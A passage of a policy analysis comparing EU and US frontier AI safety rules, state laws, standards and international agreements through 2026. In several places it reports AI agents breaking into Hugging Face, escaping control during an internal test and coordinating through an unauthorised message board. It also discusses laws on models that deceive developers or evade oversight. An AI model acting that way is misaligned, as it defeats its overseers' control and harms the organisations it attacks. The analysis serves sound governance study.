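The June directive made the European concern more urgent. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for European "AI sovereignty" from politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders, a leader of the Dutch far right. The EU was already planning to strengthen its own chips, cloud services and open-source software. One proposed law would aim to triple computing capacity in the EU, according to a researcher quoted by Soares and Jahangir. The German Marshall Fund compares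 the plans to earlier Western efforts to reduce dependence on Chinese technology, except that the EU plans target dependence on the United States.

Replacing American AI would be slow and expensive. The Decoder points out that European AI companies have fallen behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and power plants. In the 2025 joint statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and align its technology security requirements with those of the US. The EU is therefore trying to reduce its dependence on American AI, but needs to buy more American hardware to do so.

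Each side also worries about losing investment. German officials fear that strict rules will hold back industry, and American officials fear that slowing their companies would help China. Greer complained in July that the EU's fines on Google added up to more than 2% of the EU budget. These worries make mutual recognition harder. Accepting American safety tests would make the EU depend on the US for information about AI risks as well as for the models, while accepting European rulings would give officials in Brussels more influence over one of America's most valuable industries.

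In 2025 von der Leyen called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence", but in September 2026 she said Europe could get the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it. Some members of the European Parliament doubted her plan to influence the AI race because most leading developers are elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface said Europe still needs enough technical depth to keep its advantages in applying AI. ENISA's five-month wait supports her point, because testers without their own expertise and secure facilities have little to offer a developer in return for early access.

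This obstacle will probably last longer than the others, but both sides could reduce it. The US could promise in writing that future export restrictions will exempt allied governments and vetted companies that defend critical systems. The EU could show that it applies the AI Act just as strictly to European developers, including Mistral. The American threat against Mistral also gives the EU a reason to want settled rules, because its own AI companies need customers abroad.

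### Both sides keep changing their rules

Officials can only align rules that stay in place long enough to compare. Since 2023, one side has usually been changing its approach while the other was implementing its own.

| Period | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to January 2025 | The AI Act passes and enters into force, but no duties apply yet | The 2023 order calls for compulsory reports on the largest models |
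| January to July 2025 | The first bans apply, and experts finish the Code of Practice | Trump revokes the 2023 order and has agencies review work done under it |
| August 2025 to May 2026 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, but the AI Office cannot yet enforce them | CAISI tests models by agreement; Trump challenges state laws |
| June to August 2026 | The Digital Omnibus postpones high-risk duties; enforcement begins for general-purpose models | Trump signs the June 2026 order; the export restrictions last 18 days |
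| September to December 2026 | The AI Office questions developers | Companies sign the White House accord |

The two approaches came closest to matching in August 2026, when the deadline for the US review framework fell a day before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began. For the first time, both governments had a working system for the most capable models, but the US system was secret and voluntary, while the EU's was public and binding.

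Frequent changes also waste the work of officials who do cooperate. If European and American scientists had agreed in 2024 on how to report the results of the 2023 order's tests, the agreement would have lost most of its purpose in January 2025. Companies face the same problem, and Control Risks advises them to expect continued friction and build compliance systems that can adapt to each jurisdiction.

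The EU and US could coordinate better if each warned the other before changing a threshold or test, and if their technical agencies had an agreement that did not depend on a particular president or Commission. Freezing the rules would work less well because AI models change every few months. A US law would also slow the largest changes in US policy, because repealing it would take another act of Congress.

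### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the US have tried to align their AI policies through a permanent forum, the Trade and Technology Council. They created it in June 2021, when the Biden administration wanted to repair relations after disputes during Trump's first term. Ministers and commissioners first met in Pittsburgh that September. Its working groups dealt with AI standards as well as export controls, investment screening and supply chains.

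In December 2022 the council published a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating trustworthy AI and managing its risks. It planned work in three areas:

- shared definitions of important AI terms
- cooperation on international technical standards and on tools for measuring trustworthiness
- monitoring of existing and emerging risks

Work on shared definitions made the most visible progress. Experts published a first list of 65 terms in May 2023 and a revised edition in April 2024. Such a list can prevent simple misunderstandings, such as when engineers in two countries use the same word for different kinds of test. But the list was not binding, so European companies still had to follow the definitions in the AI Act, and US agencies could use their own.

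Cooperation on testing was only beginning when the council stopped meeting. At its sixth and last meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the two sides announced a dialogue between the EU's new AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. Nine months later Trump returned to office, and his administration turned the institute into CAISI and changed its priorities. The 2025 joint statement covers many of the council's subjects but does not mention the council.

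ITIF considers the council a failure after "reams of meetings", which is mostly fair for its trade results. On AI, technical experts agreed on terms through the council while their governments were writing very different rules. But the council had no authority to turn that agreement into common tests, and its work depended on political support that ended with the Biden administration. A successor would need to be less ambitious and harder to abolish. It could perhaps start as a written agreement between CAISI and the AI Office to exchange test methods and incident reports.

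### Whether full harmonisation is worth having

Two independent safety systems can catch mistakes that a single system would miss. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability in 20% of the models that have it. If the EU and the US both rely on that test, those models pass in both places. If each uses its own test with the same error rate, and the errors are unrelated, only 4% of the dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) pass both tests.

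Extra testing also produces more false alarms. If two independent tests each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, the chance that at least one flags a given safe model is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

| | One shared test | Two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20% | 4% |
| Safe models that at least one test flags | 10% | 19% |

The real benefit would be smaller, because the two sides' errors are not fully independent. Both governments draw on a small group of experts, many of whom use similar methods. The 4% figure also holds only if each side learns the other's results. If the NSA doesn't tell anyone in Europe about the dangers it finds, the AI Office still misses 20% of dangerous models.

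The EU relies mainly on training compute to identify dangerous models and the US on hacking ability, so each system misses different ones. If both governments used the same method and dropped the other, some dangerous models would escape both.

The restrictions on Fable 5 are another reason for caution. If the EU had agreed to accept all US safety findings, it might have had to ban the model based on evidence it had not seen. Anthropic believed the evidence did not justify a recall. Europeans lost access even without such an agreement, because the company switched the model off worldwide. Separate rules therefore offer limited protection when one country hosts the developer, but they leave European officials free to judge a model for themselves.

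Harmonisation could also weaken protection. The US is threatening tariffs over EU digital rules, so in any deal it would probably press the EU to ask less of American companies. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had already joined the tech industry in deregulating. Others think separate rules are the greater problem, because duplicated paperwork takes up money and skilled staff that developers could use for safety.

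Governments can currently learn little from each other's rules because the US framework is unpublished and the AI Office must keep much of what companies tell it confidential.

These problems point towards limited cooperation rather than a single set of rules. The EU and the US could use the same definition of a serious incident, exchange test results and warn each other quickly about dangerous models. They could still keep separate tests and decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

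## How companies, US states and technical standards bring rules closer

EU and US practice on AI safety can converge to some extent without an agreement between the two. A company can apply one jurisdiction's strict rule to all its customers, US states can pass laws that resemble European ones, and engineers in both places can follow the same technical standards.

### When companies follow EU rules worldwide

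The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through markets. A standard example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many global companies chose to follow everywhere instead of running separate systems. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, and the AI Act meets some better than others.

- The market must be too large to give up. The EU has about 450 million people, and most frontier developers sell there.
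- The regulator must be able to enforce its rules. The AI Office has strong legal powers but a small safety unit.
- The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The EU's rules for frontier models are stricter than US federal ones.
- Companies must be unable to escape by moving. The AI Act applies wherever the developer is based, as long as it sells in the EU.
- Keeping a separate version for other markets must be impractical or too expensive.

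The last condition varies most between rules. Suppose a company earns a profit E from a product in the EU. Meeting an EU rule there costs C, extending it to other countries costs a further L, and keeping a separate version for the EU costs S. The company keeps E − C − L if it follows the rule worldwide, E − C − S if it does so only in the EU, and nothing if it stays out. It therefore follows the rule worldwide when L is less than S and C + L is less than E. The figures below are invented and in millions of euros.

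| Case | E | C | L | S | Worldwide | EU only | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse help with pathogens | 400 | 20 | 5 | 60 | 375 | 320 | Worldwide |
| Reporting incidents to the authorities | 400 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 389 | 399 | EU only |
| Launching a feature that EU rules make expensive | 15 | 20 | 5 | 10 | −10 | −15 | Stay out |

A developer would have to train or adjust a second model to keep a safeguard out of other markets, but it can easily report to one government and not another. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for how companies build and test models, and weakest for what they report to governments.

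*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to AI while the AI Act was still a proposal. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they sell abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They thought both were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, and expected the Brussels effect to be more significant than a "Washington Effect" or "Beijing Effect".

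Company safety frameworks are weak evidence for the *de facto* effect, even though the EU's Code of Practice requires them and many developers publish theirs for the whole world. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, well before the code appeared in July 2025. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the code, it said the required frameworks would build on its existing policy. At least some of the influence ran from companies to the EU, so a framework that cites the code does not show that the EU caused it. A safeguard that a developer added because of the code and then kept for customers in other countries would be better evidence, but companies seldom explain their safeguards in that much detail.

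Companies have also withheld products from Europe. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, blaming the Digital Markets Act. Meta released its Llama 4 family of models in April 2025 under terms that denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. These cases show that developers can divide the market by region. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, since Apple blamed a different law and Meta's earlier complaints about Europe were largely about using personal data for training.

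The US ban on foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which was the clearest worldwide effect of any rule in 2026. The shutdown lasted only 18 days, but a safeguard that a developer trains into a model can last as long as the model does.

The *de jure* effect depends partly on whether the EU law works. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* argues that even a temporary failure to implement the AI Act makes it less persuasive to countries considering it as a template.

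Market pressure can spread safeguards against weapons and hacking beyond Europe, because developers build many of them into the model. But the code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so the EU's procedures may spread without a common level of safety. Market pressure also does little about a dangerous model that a company never sells in Europe.

### What the three state laws require

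California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that share most of their definitions. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) came first and took effect on January 1, 2026. The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

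All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

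| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| What the developer publishes | Summary of training content | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California, with the framework from 2028 |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
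| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Other rules it accepts instead | None for these models | Federal rules on incident reporting | Federal rules on incident reporting | Equally strict federal rules, including on audits |

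The San Francisco company's model, at 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, falls below the state threshold. Its larger model, at 1.8 × 10²⁶, would be subject to all three laws and the AI Act.

### Where the state laws match EU duties

The state laws are much closer to the EU's Code of Practice than to the AI Act's rules on hiring or lending software. Both the code and the state laws require a large developer to write a safety framework, define dangerous levels of capability, choose safeguards and protect the model's parameters from theft. The main difference is that in the EU the developer sends its detailed report to the AI Office, while in the US states it must publish its framework and summaries of its risk assessments. It can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.

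A company can do much of this work once. All three states let companies include the required information in a larger document, such as the "system card" that developers often publish with a new model. The San Francisco company could test its larger model, write one detailed account for the AI Office and publish a shorter version for the states.

The state laws may go further than the AI Act on models that companies use only internally. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. In the EU, a company might not have to report on a model it never puts on the market.

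But the states define incidents much more narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI reported to the EU, injured nobody, so California's law probably did not require a report unless the agents deceived OpenAI in this way.

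If the San Francisco company learned on July 5, 2027 that an agent running on its larger model had broken into the shipping firm, it would have to report to the EU by July 10, but probably not to the states. If the agent had also escaped the company's control and moved a crane that injured a dockworker in Houston, the company would also have to report to New York and Illinois by July 8 and to California by July 20. A company that sells in all these places will probably organise its incident team around the shortest deadlines.

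None of the states would accept the EU report or another state's report in place of its own, because their laws allow only federal rules as a substitute. New York and California can accept a federal rule only for incident reporting. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a suitable federal regime could replace all of a developer's duties if it also required independent audits, but no such regime exists yet.

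### How Illinois checks compliance

Critics of California's law say the state has few ways to find out whether companies tell the truth. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) raises the broader question of whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

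Illinois requires an annual audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and examines the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares this to the audits that the EU already requires of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

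New York's legislature had included a similar audit, but negotiators removed it after months of talks that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit despite strong lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. If that framework allows the release of a model with serious hacking ability, the company can release one and still pass. Under the EU code, independent evaluators examine the model itself, which is a more direct test of danger. The Illinois audit is closest to the one in the White House accord, except that the law requires it and part of the report is public.

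The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million fine is 0.015% of revenue, 1/200 of the AI Act's maximum of 3%. A company could be fined for several violations, and bad publicity might harm it more than the fine. Still, the state laws give no official the power to block or withdraw a model because it is dangerous. They name the gravest risks, but mostly require companies to describe what they are doing about them.

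### Federal challenges to the state laws

In January 2026 the Department of Justice set up the litigation task force required by the December 2025 order against state AI laws. The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found in June that it had not done so. The order's threat to withhold broadband money depends on that list. S&P Global Market Intelligence reports that two members of the House of Representatives had asked the department to include the RAISE Act on the list.

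By July 2026 there was no known federal lawsuit against any of the three frontier laws. The Justice Department did join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law. The state agreed not to enforce that law against xAI until the court rules on a request to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A department official objected that the law forces "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) on AI companies, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That objection has little bearing on the frontier laws, which address weapons and loss of control.

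To challenge the frontier laws, the government would probably have to argue that they unconstitutionally regulate trade between states, since New York's law covers a California developer whose model operates even partly in New York. The states have a good reply in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farms outside California produced nearly all of it.

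The GW Regulatory Studies Center says federal pressure led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or withdraw AI legislation but did not stop the three frontier laws. The center expects many developers to follow the strictest of the three wherever their customers are. OpenAI supports the laws' shared approach as the basis for a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

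Congress is a greater threat to these laws than the courts, because a federal statute can override them directly. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) notes that two such attempts in Congress had failed before the White House published a proposal in March 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bipartisan House draft of June would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. It would replace those laws with federal duties modelled on the three frontier laws.

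### How a European standard shows compliance

The AI Act sets out what companies must achieve but usually not how to achieve it. A harmonised standard provides the method, and it gains its legal effect in four steps.

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard.
2. Experts from national standards bodies draft it, and those bodies comment and vote.
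3. The Commission assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers.

For example, the Act requires the maker of the CV-screening software to use sufficiently representative data. Without a standard, the company has to persuade the authorities that its own checks are good enough. If it can show that it carried out the checks listed in a standard, it is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. An authority can overturn this presumption, but it has to explain why the software still breaks the law.

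Diplo reports that the two organisations missed their 2025 deadline, which helped delay the high-risk duties. Drafting is slow because many national delegations must agree and experts must turn legal aims, such as protecting fundamental rights, into checks an engineer can perform. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was on quality management.

These standards are for high-risk systems, so finishing them would have little effect on frontier models. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but for now developers rely on the Code of Practice. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't give the developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

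### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Two documents that companies already use in Europe and the United States could help bring EU and US rules closer. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

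| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2023 | January 2023 |
| Content | Requirements for an organisation's AI management system | Guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage |
| Can a company get a certificate? | Yes, from an outside certifier | No |
| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | No | No |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, checks its own performance and corrects problems. The NIST framework covers much of the same ground, but a company can pick the parts that suit it. To get an ISO certificate, a company must show an outside auditor that its management system meets the standard. The certificate does not establish that any particular AI product is safe or lawful.

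A mapping, which NIST calls a crosswalk, is a table that matches passages in one document with passages in another. For example, it might put the NIST framework's guidance on measuring bias beside the ISO controls for data quality and effects on individuals. The maker of the CV-screening software could then see that the same bias tests are relevant to both documents, and look for topics that only one covers.

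The table cannot show that the two documents require equally good work. One company might test its software on 50 CVs and another on 50,000, and both could claim to have addressed the same row. A match with the AI Act also doesn't change a document's legal status. A mapping goes out of date when either side revises its text, and the 2025 AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the NIST framework.

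Neither document sets a limit on a model's hacking ability. A developer could hold an ISO certificate and still release a model that can break into hospital networks, as long as it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures.

A common standard for testing dangerous abilities would be more useful. The three state laws require developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, and the AI Act could give a harmonised version of the same standard legal weight in Europe. Both legal systems could then use one testing method without a treaty, although US developers would only have to explain how they use it, not follow it exactly. Hacking is the hardest ability to write a shared test for. According to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), NIST is among the agencies consulted on the US benchmark for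 hacking ability, but the benchmark is classified, so American officials cannot simply give it to an international committee.

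## What international agreements and institutions have achieved

Since 2023, governments have made pledges at four AI summits, tested models together, opened a treaty for signature and created two UN bodies. None of these arrangements gives anyone the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Their most useful results so far are shared scientific reports, better testing methods and company promises that lawmakers later turned into legal duties.

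### Pledges at four summits

| Summit | Who backed the main text at the time | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A declaration on frontier risks and a plan for a scientific review |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 16 companies backed a separate text | Company commitments on safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI |
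| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | A declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits |

All of these texts are voluntary. The review planned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. The Seoul commitments had the most practical effect. Companies promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the promise, but about a dozen had published frameworks by the end of 2025. The EU's Code of Practice and the laws of California, New York and Illinois now call for similar documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs before the Seoul summit, but the commitments gave lawmakers in Europe and the US a common starting point.

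The US and UK both refused to sign the statement at the 2025 Paris summit, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

A year later both signed in New Delhi, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the US rejected global governance of AI. The Trump administration will evidently sign an international text on AI if it gives nobody authority over American companies. The summits' statements have gained support since Bletchley, but their subject has shifted from safety towards access to AI.

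### Joint testing by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the government bodies that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after the US and UK removed the word from the names of their institutes.

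Members run the same tests on the same models and compare results. In the 2024 pilot, they tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 could answer academic questions, whether it invented facts, and how well it performed in several languages. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents that might leak private data, commit fraud or hack. The members were mainly studying the test methods, because small differences in method can change results substantially.

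If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. An institute that allows ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of recording at least one success. The two institutes could therefore test the same model on the same network and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

The network can't require a developer to hand over a model, and its findings are not binding. But the AI Office and CAISI are both members, so their scientists can work together on test methods without a new agreement between the EU and the US. The network can replace the expert work that ended with the Trade and Technology Council only if the US takes part fully, and the US was not among the nine members that ran the 2025 exercise on AI agents.

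### Company reports through the G7 Hiroshima process

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code was part of the Hiroshima process, which Japan had started that May. It lists 11 actions, such as finding risks before release, reporting incidents and investing in security.

In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added a form for developers to report how they carry out the code. The OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had filed reports by September 2025.

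Because the answers follow one format, a reader can see that one company uses outside testers and another does not. But nobody checks whether the answers are true, and a company can stop filing whenever it likes. The questions also cover general practice, so the answers would not show the AI Office how a particular model performed on a hacking test.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was the first international treaty on AI. The EU, the US and the UK were among those that signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. Signatories must also ratify the treaty to become parties to it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. US ratification would normally require the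 support of two-thirds of the Senate.

Governments that ratify the convention must ensure that AI used by public authorities is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government can either apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other measures to meet the convention's aims. The EU can rely largely on the AI Act to do this.

The convention would do little about the incidents of 2026. Countries do not have to apply it to national security activities, and it mostly excludes research and development before release. It also sets no test for hacking ability or loss of control, so although it is binding, it can be weaker on frontier models than a voluntary code.

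### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against.

The panel has already covered a current incident in a brief on AI agents, published as the General Assembly opened in September 2026 and described by the Center on International Cooperation. According to the brief, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The brief gave governments without their own testing institutes an account that came from neither the developer nor a rival power.

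The General Assembly scheduled the Global Dialogue's first sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can compare policies there, which gives countries without frontier developers a voice, but the Dialogue has no power to impose rules, so those countries gain no control over the developers.

### September 2026: three appeals in eight days

In her September 16 speech on pacing frontier development, von der Leyen pointed out that the heads of leading companies were asking for a slowdown on models that help improve their successors. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. The cooperation she planned with Canada, the UK and others would also cover verification and AI security.

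Her critics disagreed about what was wrong with the speech. Soares and Jahangir quote Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who objected that it copied Amodei's words "almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wanted more, including "clear red lines" and a plan for systems that nobody can show to be under human control. Uuk's objection matters more for policy because the Commission can already restrict a dangerous model but has not said what evidence would lead it to do so.

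The Call for Control followed on September 21, when the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with von der Leyen. They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
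- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to trusted testing.
- UN members should consider a new international institution.

The first request would change little for companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, because they already test before release and usually use outside evaluators. The proposed institution was more ambitious, but the signatories did not promise to create it, and they set no deadline for anything else.

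By September 22 the list had grown to 21 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were all missing. Although von der Leyen had signed, only eight of the EU's 27 governments were on the Finnish list.

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AI and international security on September 23. Its foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together within the UN and build a global system for governing AI. 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported the other governments' positions for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Britain's foreign secretary said the full benefits of AI depended on regulation. Kratsios replied for the US that rapid progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention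 to development and security. Russia's representative said each country should decide its own controls.

Amodei proposed three kinds of cooperation, according to Xinhua. Countries could start with narrow agreements that all can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They could also build systems to verify commitments, and adopt common tests and a way to notify one another of serious incidents. The weapons ban would be the easiest to sign, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from making such weapons by any means. That convention has no inspection system, so a new ban would have the same weakness unless governments also accepted verification.

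Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of every step an agent takes. These would have helped other companies recognise an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Attackers could also learn from them what works, so governments would probably have to limit who sees them.

The meeting was a briefing and led to no binding decision. All five permanent members of the Council have a veto, and the US and Russian statements show why a resolution creating an AI regulator would be very unlikely to pass.

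### The Paris Call of November 9

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the next attempt at the Élysée Palace, with about 50 participants joining by video. Companies signed alongside governments this time, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the result as a "structured framework for cooperation". It has three commitments:

1. **Evaluation.** Signatories will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository of test methods and results.
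2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and support independent evaluation where appropriate. They will also put in place ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
3. **Warning.** Signatories will share information on serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents, and align the way they classify them. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

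The Paris Call's promise about internal use could matter most, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal tests like the one during which OpenAI's agents escaped. A signatory with no way to stop an unreleased model would break that promise, even if it broke no EU law.

The lists of signatories changed within a day.

| List | Countries | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian government, November 9 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |
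| Dutch government, November 10 | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK | The same companies, without Sakana AI |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also names four civil society signatories, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. It omits the word "verification", which the French and Dutch versions include among the matters that need urgent results.

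The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The European Commission is not listed as a signatory either, though von der Leyen had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier. The Commission's absence matters less than that of the US because the AI Act already gives it powers over the companies that signed.

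CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was weak, and the text supports that criticism because it sets no shared limit on risk and no penalty. Signatories promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incident reports. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Many such duties are already law in the EU, but the US federal government has set no mandatory safety standards for these models. The promise therefore adds least in the US, where most of the leading developers are based.

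A voluntary agreement can still be useful if it leads to something firmer, as the Seoul commitments did. The public repository will be an early test of the Paris Call, because anyone will be able to see whether its signatories have published their results.

### Chinese policy on AI safety

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI services to its public to file with the authorities, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. In that respect China is stricter than the EU, where developers can release a model without approval. But the assessment largely covers a model's output, including on politics, and passing it does not show that the model cannot hack.

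Chinese officials also pay attention to the AI risks that concern the EU and US. At the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, in 2023, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). On September 14, 2026, Chinese officials released version 3.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the classification of risks and recommends countermeasures. The framework is guidance, so its effect depends on whether regulators turn it into rules.

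China prefers international institutions that include developing countries. It supports a central role for the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Such a body could help poorer countries get access to AI. It would also give China more influence over global rules while the US stays out of most efforts to write them.

Chinese companies have taken part in some of these efforts. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments. Reuters had expected DeepSeek and Moonshot to brief the Security Council, but none of the four invited speakers in Xinhua's accounts of the meeting was from a Chinese company.

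### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration rejects global rules but is willing to deal directly with China. US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

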